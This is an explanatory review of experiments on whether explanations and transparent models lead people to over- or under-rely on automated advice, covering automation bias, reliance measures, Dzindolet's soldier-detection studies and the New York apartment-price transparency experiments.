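# Explanations, transparent models and misplaced trust: the experimental evidence

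## What the claim says and how misplaced trust is measured

People who get advice from a computer program usually have to decide whether to take it. A doctor reads a suggested diagnosis, a loan officer a credit score, or a student a chatbot's answer to a physics problem, often without the time or means to check it. Much of the research on explainable AI is based on the expectation that people will decide better if they can see how the model works, or at least read an explanation of its output. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested that expectation in experiments since around 2000. Some of the experiments support it. In others, people who saw more of the model or read an explanation trusted the model more than its accuracy justified, or missed more of its mistakes.

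Max Shen's *Trust in AI* (2022) collects several statements of this expectation. The US standards institute NIST calls explainability necessary for determining that an AI system is trustworthy, an editorial in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* calls opening algorithms to interpretation a necessary first step, and Google's guidance on AI calls interpretability crucial. A decent argument for this view is that someone who can see inside a model can find a flaw before it causes an error. Shen's example is an image classifier that recognises "chocolate sauce" by the spoons in the picture. Anyone who knows this can predict that the classifier will miss sauce without spoons and report sauce wherever there are spoons.

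Shen nevertheless thinks that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. To trust a model, on this account, is to predict that it will do a particular job well enough, and anyone who can run the model on whatever inputs they like can gather the evidence for that prediction without looking inside. (Doctors trust electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work.) Looking inside may even do harm, because "explanations & transparency can increase trust unwarrantedly". Shen supports this with three findings:

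1. People assign transparent models higher levels of automation than black-box models, even when the transparent model performs worse.
2. People correct fewer of the mistakes that a transparent model makes.
3. In older studies of automation, knowing why a system erred raised people's trust in it, even where that trust was unwarranted.

Shen cites *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), by Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, for the findings about transparent models, though the statement about levels of automation goes beyond what that study measured. The older work is by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2003). The following sections compare each part of the claim with the experiments. The parts concern how much of a job people hand over, what they do when the model errs, and how they feel about the model, and a result about one is easily mistaken for a result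 about another.

### Transparent models, black boxes and explanations

A transparent model is one whose inner workings the user can see and follow. The usual example in experiments is a linear formula with its coefficients displayed. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a model of New York apartment prices that adds $350,000 for every bathroom, and a participant who saw the coefficients could in principle redo the sum by hand. They call such a model "clear"; other researchers write "interpretable". With a black-box model, the user sees the output but not the calculation behind it. In the apartment experiments, the clear and black-box models were the same formula with the same predictions, and only the display differed. So "black box" in these studies describes what the user sees, and a black-box model need not be complicated.

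An explanation is information, given with a model's output, about why the model produced it. It may be a list of the most influential factors, a highlighted patch of an X-ray or a paragraph of prose, and it may not reflect what the model actually did. Designers usually add it afterwards, using a second procedure that approximates the model. Shen quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's point that such an explanation cannot be perfectly faithful, since a perfectly faithful one would be the model itself. Unlike the user of a transparent model, who has only the model to judge, the user of an explained black box must therefore judge both the answer and the explanation, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

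The distinction between an explanation and a transparent model is easy to miss with language models, because many of them write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) warn that people take this reasoning trace for a record of how the model reached its answer, despite evidence that the trace does not faithfully represent the computation. A reasoning trace is thus an explanation, and displaying one does not make a model more transparent in the strict sense.

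### Trust, reliance and their mismatch

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is a behaviour. Drawing on social psychology, Lee and See argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Often they don't allow it, as when an operator trusts a machine and intends to use it but has no time to switch it on, or finds that doing so is more trouble than it is worth. People also rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of them, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. A high score on a trust questionnaire is therefore weak evidence about how a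 person will respond to a system's advice.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Lee and See call trust above that level overtrust and trust below it distrust. They also describe two properties of trust that are important for the experiments. *Resolution* is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. When resolution is poor, a large drop in the machine's quality produces only a small drop in trust. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the particular function or moment that deserves it. For example, a driver might trust a route planner moderately everywhere, although it is excellent on motorways and poor in old town centres. The driver's trust is then about right on average, but too low on motorways and too high in town centres. Fully calibrated trust has to be right in each case as well as on average, and explanations are supposed to help people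 judge individual cases.

Misuse and disuse are the behavioural counterparts of overtrust and distrust. Parasuraman and Riley set out both terms in a 1997 paper on how people use automation. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Lee and See give the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is that operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit.

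The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka define automation bias, one route to misuse, as using automated cues as a shortcut instead of vigilantly seeking and processing information. It produces errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong instruction without checking it or despite contrary evidence. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment that produced both. Eighty students performed simulated flying tasks that included watching gauges and reporting positions on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could err and that the other instruments never did. Across 100 events, the aid failed six times to announce an event and gave a wrong instruction six times.

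Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an instrument they knew to be accurate contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter followed all six. Students with the aid still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 against 83.7, but the whole gain came from the 88 events on which the aid worked properly. On the other twelve, they got 5.6 right, against 11.8 for students without the aid, a difference that a single score for the whole session would not have shown.

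The same students estimated the aid's reliability at about 82%, when it was really 94%. Their estimates showed too little trust in the aid, but they relied on it too much when its instructions were wrong. Each measurement is sound but incomplete, so a researcher who took only one would have misjudged these students.

### Levels of automation

The first of Shen's three findings uses another measure, a ten-level scale of how much of a task a person hands to a machine. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) introduced the scale as part of a study of remotely controlled underwater vehicles. At level 1 the human does all the deciding. At level 5 the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level 10 the computer decides and acts by itself, and the human may never hear about it.

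People can set the level too high or too low. Shen blames too high a level for the crash of Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, whose pilots kept relying on the autopilot after an altimeter had failed, and too low a level for the wreck of the *Costa Concordia*, whose captain steered manually off the computer's route and struck a shallow reef. Choosing a level differs from accepting a piece of advice because it settles in advance who will decide a whole class of cases. To test the statement about levels directly, an experimenter would have to let people choose how much to hand over, once for a transparent model and once for a black box. Measuring how closely people follow a model's predictions while they keep the final say is useful, but it doesn't test that statement.

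### The measures, and a worked example

Nobody can measure interpretability directly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make this point well: an experimenter can vary something concrete, such as whether the coefficients are visible, and can record something concrete, such as whether people spot an error, and the word "interpretable" has to earn its meaning from the connection between the two. The same goes for misplaced trust. For advice that a person either accepts or rejects, everything follows from four counts:

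- *a*, right advice accepted
- *b*, wrong advice accepted
- *c*, right advice rejected
- *d*, wrong advice rejected

These invented figures show how the measures behave. An aid answers 100 yes-or-no questions (*N* = 100) and gets 80 right. Without explanations, a user accepts 72 of the right answers and 8 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the user accepts 76 and 14. Since each question has only two possible answers, a user who rejects a wrong answer ends up with the right one, and a user who rejects a right answer ends up with the wrong one.

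| Measure | Formula | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | (*a* + *b*) / *N* | 80% | 90% |
| Overreliance | *b* / (*b* + *d*) | 40% | 70% |
| Underreliance | *c* / (*a* + *c*) | 10% | 5% |
| False trust | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 10% | 15.6% |
| Team accuracy | (*a* + *d*) / *N* | 84% | 82% |

The user agrees with the aid more often and does slightly worse. Underreliance has halved, which is a real benefit, but there were only 80 × 10% = 8 rejected right answers to rescue in the first place, and the explanations rescued four of them at the price of six more accepted errors. (A study that compared the user only with the aid working alone, at 80%, would report a success in both conditions.)

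Suppose the researcher had recorded only acceptance. A rise from 80% to 90% is compatible with the table above, but it is equally compatible with explanations that work very well. In that case, the ten extra acceptances could be eight right answers and two wrong ones, and team accuracy would climb from 84% to 90%. Each additional right answer accepted adds one correct decision and each additional wrong answer accepted removes one, so the effect on accuracy depends entirely on how many of the extra acceptances are right, which the acceptance rate doesn't show.

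An acceptance rate equal to the aid's accuracy does not show that a user can tell the aid's right answers from its wrong ones. The user in this example can, and before the explanations are added, accepts 80% of the answers when 80% are right. A user who accepted 80 answers at random would have the same acceptance rate, but would on average accept 64 right answers and 16 wrong ones, giving a team accuracy of 68%.

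In the invented figures, the user rejected 20 answers before seeing the explanations, of which 8 were right and 12 wrong. The explanations led the user to accept 10 of these, 4 right and 6 wrong, which is the same two-to-three ratio. One would expect this result if the explanations carried no information about whether an answer was correct and only made the user more willing to accept it. Experimenters who want to know whether explanations persuade or inform have to look for this pattern, and they can find it only if they count right and wrong advice separately.

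*Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) observes that researchers treat calibrated trust and appropriate reliance as separate concepts but measure them in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users go along with the AI. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) searched two databases for experiments that measured appropriate reliance, meaning that people distinguish correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. They kept 22 papers from 729 search results. The papers they excluded included several whose measures, such as agreement with the AI or switches to its answer, could not show whether the reliance was appropriate.

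### Where the numbers stop being comparable

False trust is the newest measure in the table. Palod and colleagues define it as the probability that an answer is wrong, given that the user judged it correct. It suits a user who wants to know how far to trust their own approvals. But, as they point out, a user who judges every answer wrong gets the lowest score. (Strictly, the fraction is then 0/0, but a user who approves one obviously right answer and rejects the rest does score zero.) They therefore report it alongside precision, which is just 100% minus false trust, and recall, the share of right answers that the user judged correct, which is 100% minus underreliance.

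False trust also depends on how accurate the aid is. A user who accepts everything has a false-trust rate of 20% with the aid in the example and 50% with an aid that is right half the time. Palod and colleagues deliberately showed each participant four right answers and four wrong ones, because with a nearly perfect model even thoughtless acceptance looks good and every kind of explanation seems to work. That is a sensible choice for an experiment, but the resulting percentage doesn't apply to a model with a different error rate. Overreliance is safer to compare across models because its denominator contains only wrong advice, so a user who accepts everything scores 100% whatever the aid's accuracy.

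Studies do not all define "overreliance" the same way. In *sequential* studies, which are the large majority in the review by Raees and Papangelis, people give their own answer, see the advice, then answer again. This design allows a narrower definition. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, counts overreliance only when people who had the right answer gave it up for wrong advice. It reports overreliance on 1.7% of the occasions when the humans were initially correct, and underreliance on 3.9% of the opportunities for help. The 1.7% is not comparable with the 40% and 70% in the table, because it leaves out everyone who began with a wrong answer and accepted another wrong one, and it divides by all the occasions on which people started out right.

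When the answer is a quantity, such as a price, acceptance becomes a matter of degree, and researchers use the weight of advice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues write it as

$$\frac{|u_2 - u_1|}{|m - u_1|}$$

where $u_1$ is the person's first estimate, $m$ the model's prediction and $u_2$ the final estimate after seeing it. A person who ignores the model scores 0, one who splits the difference scores 0.5, and one who adopts the prediction outright scores 1. A simpler measure is deviation, the distance between the final estimate and the prediction, but deviation cannot separate a person who was persuaded from one who agreed all along. Say the model predicts $1,000,000 and two people finish at $900,000 (invented figures again). Both deviate by $100,000. If one started at $600,000 and the other at $880,000, their weights of advice are 0.75 and 0.17.

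The formula is undefined when the first estimate equals the prediction, and because it uses absolute values, a person who moves away from the advice also gets a positive score. More seriously, like the acceptance rate, it doesn't account for whether the model is right. A weight of 0.75 is good when the model is right and bad when the model is badly wrong, so experimenters can assess calibration only by comparing the weight people give to good predictions with the weight they give to bad ones.

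All of these measures require someone to know whether the advice is right or wrong, or at least to know the true price. With language models, this is often not possible. Ibrahim and colleagues note that the output may be partly correct, or may concern a personal or ethical choice with no agreed standard. A user who keeps the good part of a chatbot's answer and drops the rest has relied on it rather well, but the table has no category for this case.

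## Early experiments on explaining why an automated aid errs

Around 2000, Mary Dzindolet, a psychologist at Cameron University in Oklahoma, and several colleagues studied when people follow a machine's advice and when they ignore it. They used photographs of hillsides, some of which had a soldier in them, so each piece of advice could be scored as right or wrong. The US Army Research Laboratory published part of the work. The army was giving its personnel automated aids on the assumption that a person and a computer together would do better than either alone, which was only sometimes true. Shen's third finding, that people trust a system more once they know why it errs, comes from these experiments.

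### Advice before the decision

Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) describe the basic task in *A Framework of Automation Use*. Students looked at about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma, each shown for about three quarters of a second. Roughly half contained a single soldier, sometimes in plain view and sometimes well camouflaged. The students had a "contrast detector" to help them, which the experimenters described as a computer routine that scanned each photograph for contrasts suggesting a human being. After each slide it displayed either "present" with a red circle or "absent" with a green one. The student then had unlimited time to say whether there had been a soldier, and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. Missing a soldier and reporting one who wasn't there counted as equally serious mistakes.

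A separate paper on this experiment, *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, reports that it used 91 students and 226 slides. Some students worked without the detector. The others had one that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, and they knew its accuracy from early on. The students' probability of error was .27 when the detector was wrong, which measures overreliance, and .13 when it was right, which measures underreliance. Dzindolet and colleagues concluded that people misused the detector more than they disused it, however accurate it was.

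The gap between .27 and .13 is good evidence that the detector's advice swayed the students, but it doesn't show that the advice swayed them too much. Suppose a student ignored the detector, and its mistakes fell on slides no harder than the rest. The student would err equally often whether the detector was right or wrong, so the rates of overreliance and underreliance would be equal. Paying any attention to the detector raises the first rate and lowers the second.

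A rough calculation makes the point. If both rates held for the detector that was right 90% of the time, students using it would have erred on 0.1 × 27% + 0.9 × 13% = 14.4% of the slides. By copying the detector every time they would have erred on only 10%, so by this standard they relied on it too little. With the detector that was right 60% of the time, the same sum gives 18.6% errors, against 40% for copying, and the students were wise to keep thinking for themselves. (The published rates come from a signal-detection analysis and not from a plain count of wrong answers, so these totals are only approximate.)

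More worryingly, Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students relied more on the more reliable detectors, although a sensible user would follow a detector that is right nine times in ten much more readily than one that is barely better than chance. Lee and See would call this insensitivity to accuracy poor resolution. One possible reason is that the students heard about the accuracy early on and were not reminded of it. Dzindolet and colleagues suggest that feedback after every slide might have changed the result.

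### Advice after the decision

In other experiments, the students gave their answer and confidence rating before seeing the detector's answer, so they could not use it as a shortcut. After the 200 slides, the experimenters told some of them how many errors they and the detector had made. Each student then had to choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, and to justify the choice in writing. The experimenters would pick ten slides at random and pay 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer.

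Disuse was widespread. Most students chose their own answers, including 81% of those who had just learned that the detector was far better than they were. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, which the 2001 report also describes, 67% ignored the decisions of an aid that had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

Dzindolet and colleagues lean towards the view that the order of events alone explains the results, with people relying too much on advice that comes first and too little on advice that comes afterwards. They rightly call the comparison indirect evidence, because the experiments differ in more than their timing. A student who sees "present" before answering is deciding about one slide and keeps control of the answer, whereas a student choosing between two sets of answers has to hand over everything or nothing. That second choice is closer to setting a level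 of automation than to accepting a piece of advice. Someone who would never hand over the whole task might well let the word "present" decide their answer when they were unsure what they had seen.

The stakes were also low. Suppose a student had made 40 errors on 200 slides and the detector had made 20. These figures are invented, but their ratio matches the one in the experiment by Moes and colleagues. The student could expect to get eight out of ten answers right alone and nine by using the detector's answers, so choosing their own would cost them 50 cents.

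The written justifications suggest that some students knew this and did not mind. In one experiment, 23% of those who refused the detector wrote that they trusted it less than they trusted themselves. When the detector had made about as many errors as the student, 71% wrote that switching would not earn them more, which is true but is no reason to prefer their own answers. Others felt obliged to be paid for their own work, and one wrote that this seemed "more 'fair' to me". Such reasons were more common when the aid was another person (44%) than when it was a machine (17%). An explanation of the detector's errors is unlikely to persuade a student who objected on grounds of fairness.

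### What people compare the machine with

The students started out with high expectations of the machine. In one experiment, the researchers promised some students help from the contrast detector and others the previous participant's answers, and warned both groups that the help would not be perfect. Before seeing any slides, the students predicted how many errors their aid would make in 200 trials. Those promised the machine expected 14.19 errors on average (about 93% accuracy), while those promised the person's answers expected 46.17 (about 77%). Guessing would get half the answers right.

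Dzindolet and colleagues call this a "bias toward automation", which is easily confused with automation bias. It is an expectation people have before they use an aid, whereas automation bias is a way of using the aid. It is unclear why students from the same university who expected a nearly perfect machine went on to refuse one that was merely better than they were.

Their framework of automation use offers a partial answer. They argue that use depends on how reliable the aid seems compared with the user, and they call the outcome of this comparison the aid's *perceived utility*. People tend to overestimate their own ability, so an aid can be better than its user and still seem worse. Making an aid more accurate may therefore not change how much people use it until it seems better than they are. This fits a study they cite, by Lee and Moray, in which participants ran a simulated orange juice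 plant. Participants could run each of three subsystems by hand or automatically, and one of the subsystems failed from time to time. They rarely changed which subsystems they ran by hand during a session, even after a failure, and how much they used the automation depended on how good they thought it was relative to themselves.

Dzindolet and colleagues call the perceived-utility comparison a social process. Their framework also has a cognitive part, which is automation bias. Their example is an American Airlines flight to Cali in 1995, whose crew typed part of a navigation beacon's code and picked the first beacon on the computer's list. That beacon was in Bogotá, behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it and hit a mountain. The third part is motivation. People working in a group often make less effort when they think the others can manage without them, and an operator working with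 a machine may do the same. Tiredness, boredom and other work make this more likely. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, people relied too much on an automated monitor only when they had two other tasks to do by hand. They also became complacent when the monitor's reliability stayed constant, whether at 87.5% or only 56.25%, but not when it alternated between the two.

The framework is less clear about the effect of higher stakes. Dzindolet and colleagues expect high stakes to make people work harder and rely less on the machine, which can lead to disuse. They mention Gulf War soldiers who said in interviews that they had switched off their automated systems. Yet they also predict that larger rewards would have reduced disuse in their own experiments. Both predictions could be true in different circumstances, but the experiments did not vary the stakes, so they can't test either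 one.

The comparison between the aid and oneself is the most useful part of the framework for thinking about explanations, because it suggests two ways to persuade someone to use a machine. One is to give them better information about how often they and the machine are each right. In a later experiment by Dzindolet, Beck and Pierce, feedback on the detector's superior performance, given after each slide or at the end, reduced disuse, though judging by the 81% figure, many people can resist such feedback. The other way is to change how they interpret the machine's errors.

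### Telling people why the detector might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) took up the second possibility in *The role of trust in automation reliance*. In three studies, Cameron University students did the same task with the Fort Sill slides. The students at first considered the detector trustworthy and reliable. After watching it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the experimenters gave them a reason why it might err.

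Study 3 tested the effect of giving such a reason. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a later review of research on explainable AI, the explanation was that the shading of a tree can look like a human being and mislead the detector. The detectors made either half as many errors as the participants or twice as many. Students who received the explanation trusted and relied on the detector more, but they relied on the inferior detector as often as on the superior one.

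The researchers attribute this to the students' high expectations. On their account, people who expect a nearly perfect machine will notice when it makes an obvious mistake, such as reporting a soldier on a plainly empty slope. If they see no reason for the mistake, they are likely to conclude that the machine doesn't work, and their trust collapses. An explanation makes the same mistake look like an understandable error by a machine that otherwise works, so trust recovers whether or not the machine is reliable.

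The explanation was equally true of both detectors. Tree shading can mislead a detector that errs on one slide in ten and also one that errs on four in ten. A student who knows this can anticipate the kind of mistake but not how often it will happen, which the student needs to know to decide whose answers are better. It makes sense, then, that the explanation raised reliance on both detectors.

This is also why one explanation can cure disuse and cause misuse. Suppose that students make 40 errors on 200 slides, that the better detector makes 20 and the worse one 80, and that each student must choose whose answers to use, as in the coupon experiments. Without an explanation, 20% of the students choose the detector. With an explanation, 60% do. These figures are invented, apart from the ratios of half and double, but they show how the same change in behaviour affects the average number of errors:

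| Detector | Without explanation | With explanation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better (20 errors) | 36 | 28 | 8 fewer |
| Worse (80 errors) | 48 | 64 | 16 more |

An experimenter who had tested only the better detector would have reported that explanations help people overcome an irrational distrust of machines, and one who had tested only the worse detector would have reported that explanations are dangerous, even though the students did the same thing in both cases. The loss is larger than the gain because the worse detector makes 40 more errors than the students, while the better one makes only 20 fewer. Someone planning to introduce such an explanation would first want to know how good the machine is compared with its users, and if they knew that, they might do better to tell the users directly.

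In principle, performance feedback such as a running score would favour the better detector and count against the worse one, so any trust it produced would depend on what the machine had done. But people could use the explanation to excuse any number of errors.

Shen describes people as knowing why a system *erred*, but the students in the 2003 experiment learned only why it *might* err. Nobody told them, for example, that the detector had mistaken a dark patch on a particular slide for a soldier. Such a diagnosis could help a person reject one answer and keep the next. The general explanation could also have helped a little, since students might have been more suspicious of "present" on slides full of shadows. But this would have been hard after seeing a slide for less than a second, and misleading shadows explain only false alarms, not why the detector might miss a soldier who is there.

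The experiment supports a narrower claim than people often draw from it. Giving students at one university a single general explanation for a simple detector's errors raised their trust in it and their reliance on it. The students had no special knowledge of how the detector worked, and they did not see its workings or receive a reason for each of its answers. Trained soldiers who used the same detector for months might have learned its weaknesses from experience, with or without an explanation.

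*Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested explanations of particular outputs in a similar military setting. Participants manoeuvred a simulated ship to find out which of six others was hostile. An imperfect but good aid highlighted the most likely suspect, and half of the participants also saw a statement explaining the choice. People often followed the aid and became faster and more accurate, although they still missed hostile ships. The statements made little difference to any of these results. Because the aid performed well, the experiment did not test whether such statements would lead people to follow a bad one, but it does suggest that explaining a machine's output does not always produce the large effect found in 2003.

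### Expert systems in the 1990s

The idea that explanations make people accept a computer's advice predates the contrast detector. In the 1980s and 1990s many companies and hospitals experimented with expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules taken from human specialists. The programs' designers considered the ability to explain a recommendation one of the most important features, but there was little evidence about how explanations affected users.

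Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested this with 20 practising auditors, who evaluated the conclusions of a simulated system for diagnosing problems in an audit. The system offered three kinds of explanation:

- A *trace* lists the steps by which the system got from the facts of the case to its conclusion.
- A *justification* gives the reasons why those steps are sound, for example the accounting principle behind a rule.
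- A *strategy* explanation describes the overall plan that the system follows in tackling the problem.

Explanations made the auditors more willing to accept the system's advice. Of the three types, justifications, which argued for the conclusion, changed their attitudes most, even though traces gave the fullest record of how the system had reached it.

The participants were professionals working on problems from their own field, so the study usefully complements the experiments with students. But it measured acceptance of the advice, which is desirable only when the advice is good. Ye and Johnson expect their findings to apply in other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to verify. If they are right, explanations are persuasive in the same fields where users find it hardest to discover that the advice was wrong.

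In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (1999), Jaap Dijkstra found that 36 of 71 people agreed with an expert system every time it gave incorrect advice. They reported less mental effort than the others, remembered less when questioned afterwards and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra interpreted this using the Elaboration Likelihood Model, a social psychology theory in which people are sometimes persuaded by thinking through an argument and sometimes by superficial signs that its source is credible. On this interpretation, the people who always agreed had hardly studied the advice and had trusted the system instead.

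The poor recall makes it plausible that carelessness caused the agreement, but the comparison can't establish this because Dijkstra did not randomly assign people to study the advice carefully or carelessly. Someone who already found the wrong answer convincing, and so thought the case was easy, would also have had little reason to study the advice.

An earlier experiment, reported in *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998), did compare sources directly. It gave 84 people advice attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser. People considered the expert system more objective and rational, even though the arguments were the same. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice was attributed to an expert system and written as production rules, the "if this, then that" statements from which such systems are built. This format may have made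 the argument look more like the work of a competent machine without making it any better.

This suggests a second way an explanation could raise trust without helping people catch errors. In the soldier experiments, the explanation gave people a reason to excuse mistakes they had noticed. With Dijkstra's expert systems, an explanation could reassure people before they looked for mistakes, and even a poor one could do so if they barely read it. But if the mere presence of an explanation had reassured the auditors, a trace should have worked about as well as a justification, so at least some of them probably read the explanations.

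## Experiments that show or hide how a model works

Dzindolet's students heard why the contrast detector might err but never saw how it worked. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether people do better when they can see inside a model. In their four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model made the same predictions for everyone, but only some people saw its coefficients. The researchers registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, so readers can tell which results they had predicted.

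The experiments tested whether people could work out what the model would predict, whether they would follow its good predictions, and whether they would notice when it was badly wrong. Only their ability to work out the model's predictions improved, and only for the simpler of the two models. Someone who favours transparent models would probably have expected all three to improve.

### One formula, several displays

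The apartments came from the Upper West Side of Manhattan and had sold between 2013 and 2015. Every participant saw eight facts about each one: bedrooms, bathrooms, square footage, total rooms, days on the market, maintenance fee, and the distances to the subway and to a school. The simpler model used two of these facts, the number of bathrooms *b* and the area in square feet *s*:

$$\text{price in dollars} = 350{,}000\,b + 1{,}000\,s - 260{,}000$$

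For a one-bathroom apartment of 925 square feet, this gives $1,015,000. Participants saw predictions rounded to the nearest $100,000, which made this one $1.0 million. The apartment had sold for $925,000.

The larger model kept these three numbers and added a coefficient for each of the other six facts. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices. With one exception, the researchers used only apartments for which the two models gave the same rounded prediction. Any difference in behaviour therefore had to come from the display.

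Experiment 1 randomly assigned 1,250 US residents, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight features and either visible coefficients (a transparent model) or hidden ones (a black box). The fifth group had no model. People with a transparent model also read a description of it in plain English. People with a black box could see which features the model used, but not how it used them.

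Everyone practised on ten apartments and learned the true price of each. The groups with a model also saw its predictions, so even those with a black box had ten examples of how accurate it was. Everyone then estimated the prices of twelve new apartments without feedback. For each one, people with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction and rated their confidence in it before giving their own estimate. Of these twelve apartments, the first ten were typical, and the last two were odd in a way that made the model's predictions much too high.

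The first three columns of figures below show averages for the ten typical apartments, and the last shows the average estimate for apartment 12, which the model priced at $1.5 million.

| Display | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of estimate from the model's prediction | Distance of estimate from the true price | Estimate for apartment 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparent, two features | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
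| Transparent, eight features | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Black box, two features | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
| Black box, eight features | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 | – |

### Typical apartments

As the researchers had predicted, people who saw the two-feature formula were much better than the others at guessing its output. People who saw all eight coefficients made larger errors than any other group, including those who saw no coefficients and had to rely on the practice examples. A model can thus be fully transparent in the strict sense even though its users can't follow it.

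A computer can simulate a model faster and more precisely than a person can, but it may still be useful for a person to be able to do it. Someone who understands a model can foresee where it will fail, as in Shen's chocolate sauce example. The people with the two-feature formula should therefore have had an advantage on the odd apartments at the end.

The researchers also expected people to follow the transparent two-feature model more closely than the black-box model with eight features, but they found no significant difference. People followed the transparent model slightly less closely, differing from its predictions by an average of $155,000, compared with $151,000 for the black-box model. The reported test statistic implies a margin of error of roughly $12,000 on that gap. If the transparent display brought people closer to the model's predictions at all, it was unlikely to be by more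 than about $10,000, on apartments with an average price of $1.2 million.

The displays in this comparison differ both in the number of features and in whether the coefficients are visible. A cleaner test of transparency keeps the number of features the same. In the table, that test does not favor transparency either. With two features, people who saw the coefficients ended up $11,000 further from the predictions than people who did not.

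Participants would have done better to follow the model more closely. The two-feature model's errors on these ten apartments averaged about $178,000, so anyone who copied its predictions would have beaten every group in the table. People with a model did far better than people without one, but they still missed more than a third of the available improvement. Showing people the coefficients did not reduce this underreliance.

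On a five-point scale, people with the transparent two-feature model were 0.25 points more confident in its predictions than people with the black-box eight-feature model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had registered no hypothesis about this difference and found it afterwards. In an early version of the paper, they called the differences in rated confidence statistically but not practically significant, which seems right. Researchers using only a questionnaire would have reported that transparency raises trust and missed that people behaved no differently on these apartments.

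Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues review an earlier study by Vaccaro and colleagues (2018), in which people became more willing to use a system when they could adjust it, even though the adjustments had no effect.

### The apartment with three bathrooms

Apartment 12 had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The researchers invented it because no apartment in their data led both models to make the same large mistake. The two-feature formula gives

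$$350{,}000 \times 3 + 1{,}000 \times 726 - 260{,}000 = 1{,}516{,}000$$

and $700,000 of that comes from the two extra bathrooms. In reality, few buyers would pay $700,000 for them in a home with one bedroom. A person who can see the coefficient has the reason for the mistake on the screen, and the researchers' own hunch was that such people would correct the price more. They registered the hypothesis without a direction, however, because they could also imagine that people would follow a model more closely if they understood it better.

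People who saw the coefficients corrected the price less. With the two-feature model, their average estimate was $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's, whereas people who had the same model as a black box estimated $1.36 million on average. With eight features, the averages were $1.38 million and $1.25 million, respectively. Across both versions, the effect of transparency was statistically significant (*p* = 0.003).

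The apartment was invented, so it has no true price, and the claim that a lower estimate is better rests on judgement. Two sales in the paper's appendix offer a rough guide. An ordinary 788-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom sold for $1.17 million, and a 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms sold for $649,000. If the invented apartment was worth something in that range, every group overpriced it, and the people who could see the coefficients overpriced it most. The judgement therefore looks sound, but the size of the error is unknown.

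The other unusual apartment was apartment 11, the $649,000 one. The two models overpriced it by about $540,000 and $450,000. People without a model made smaller errors on it than people with one, the reverse of the result for typical apartments. The effect of transparency was ambiguous, because people with a transparent model were significantly less accurate than people with a black box, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's prediction.

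These two results are difficult to reconcile. When an estimate lies between the true price and the model's price, moving it away from one brings it closer to the other by the same amount. The measures can disagree only if many people gave estimates outside that range, for example above the model's price. So although Apartment 11 does have a true price, it is weaker evidence than the difference in accuracy suggests.

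Experiment 2 repeated the procedure with 750 new people and prices divided by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. This time the researchers predicted that people with a transparent model would correct it less, especially on apartment 12. The results for apartment 12, which the model priced at about $150,000, matched that prediction. With two-feature models, people estimated $146,000 if the model was transparent and $132,000 if it was a black box. With eight-feature models, the estimates were $136,000 and $122,000. For apartment 11, the transparent and black-box groups again did not differ significantly in how far their estimates were from the model's prediction.

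A surprising result is much better evidence when researchers predict it in advance and find it again. The difference in rated confidence, by contrast, shrank to almost nothing and was no longer significant, so it is hard to argue that people followed the bad prediction because seeing the coefficients had made them more confident in the model.

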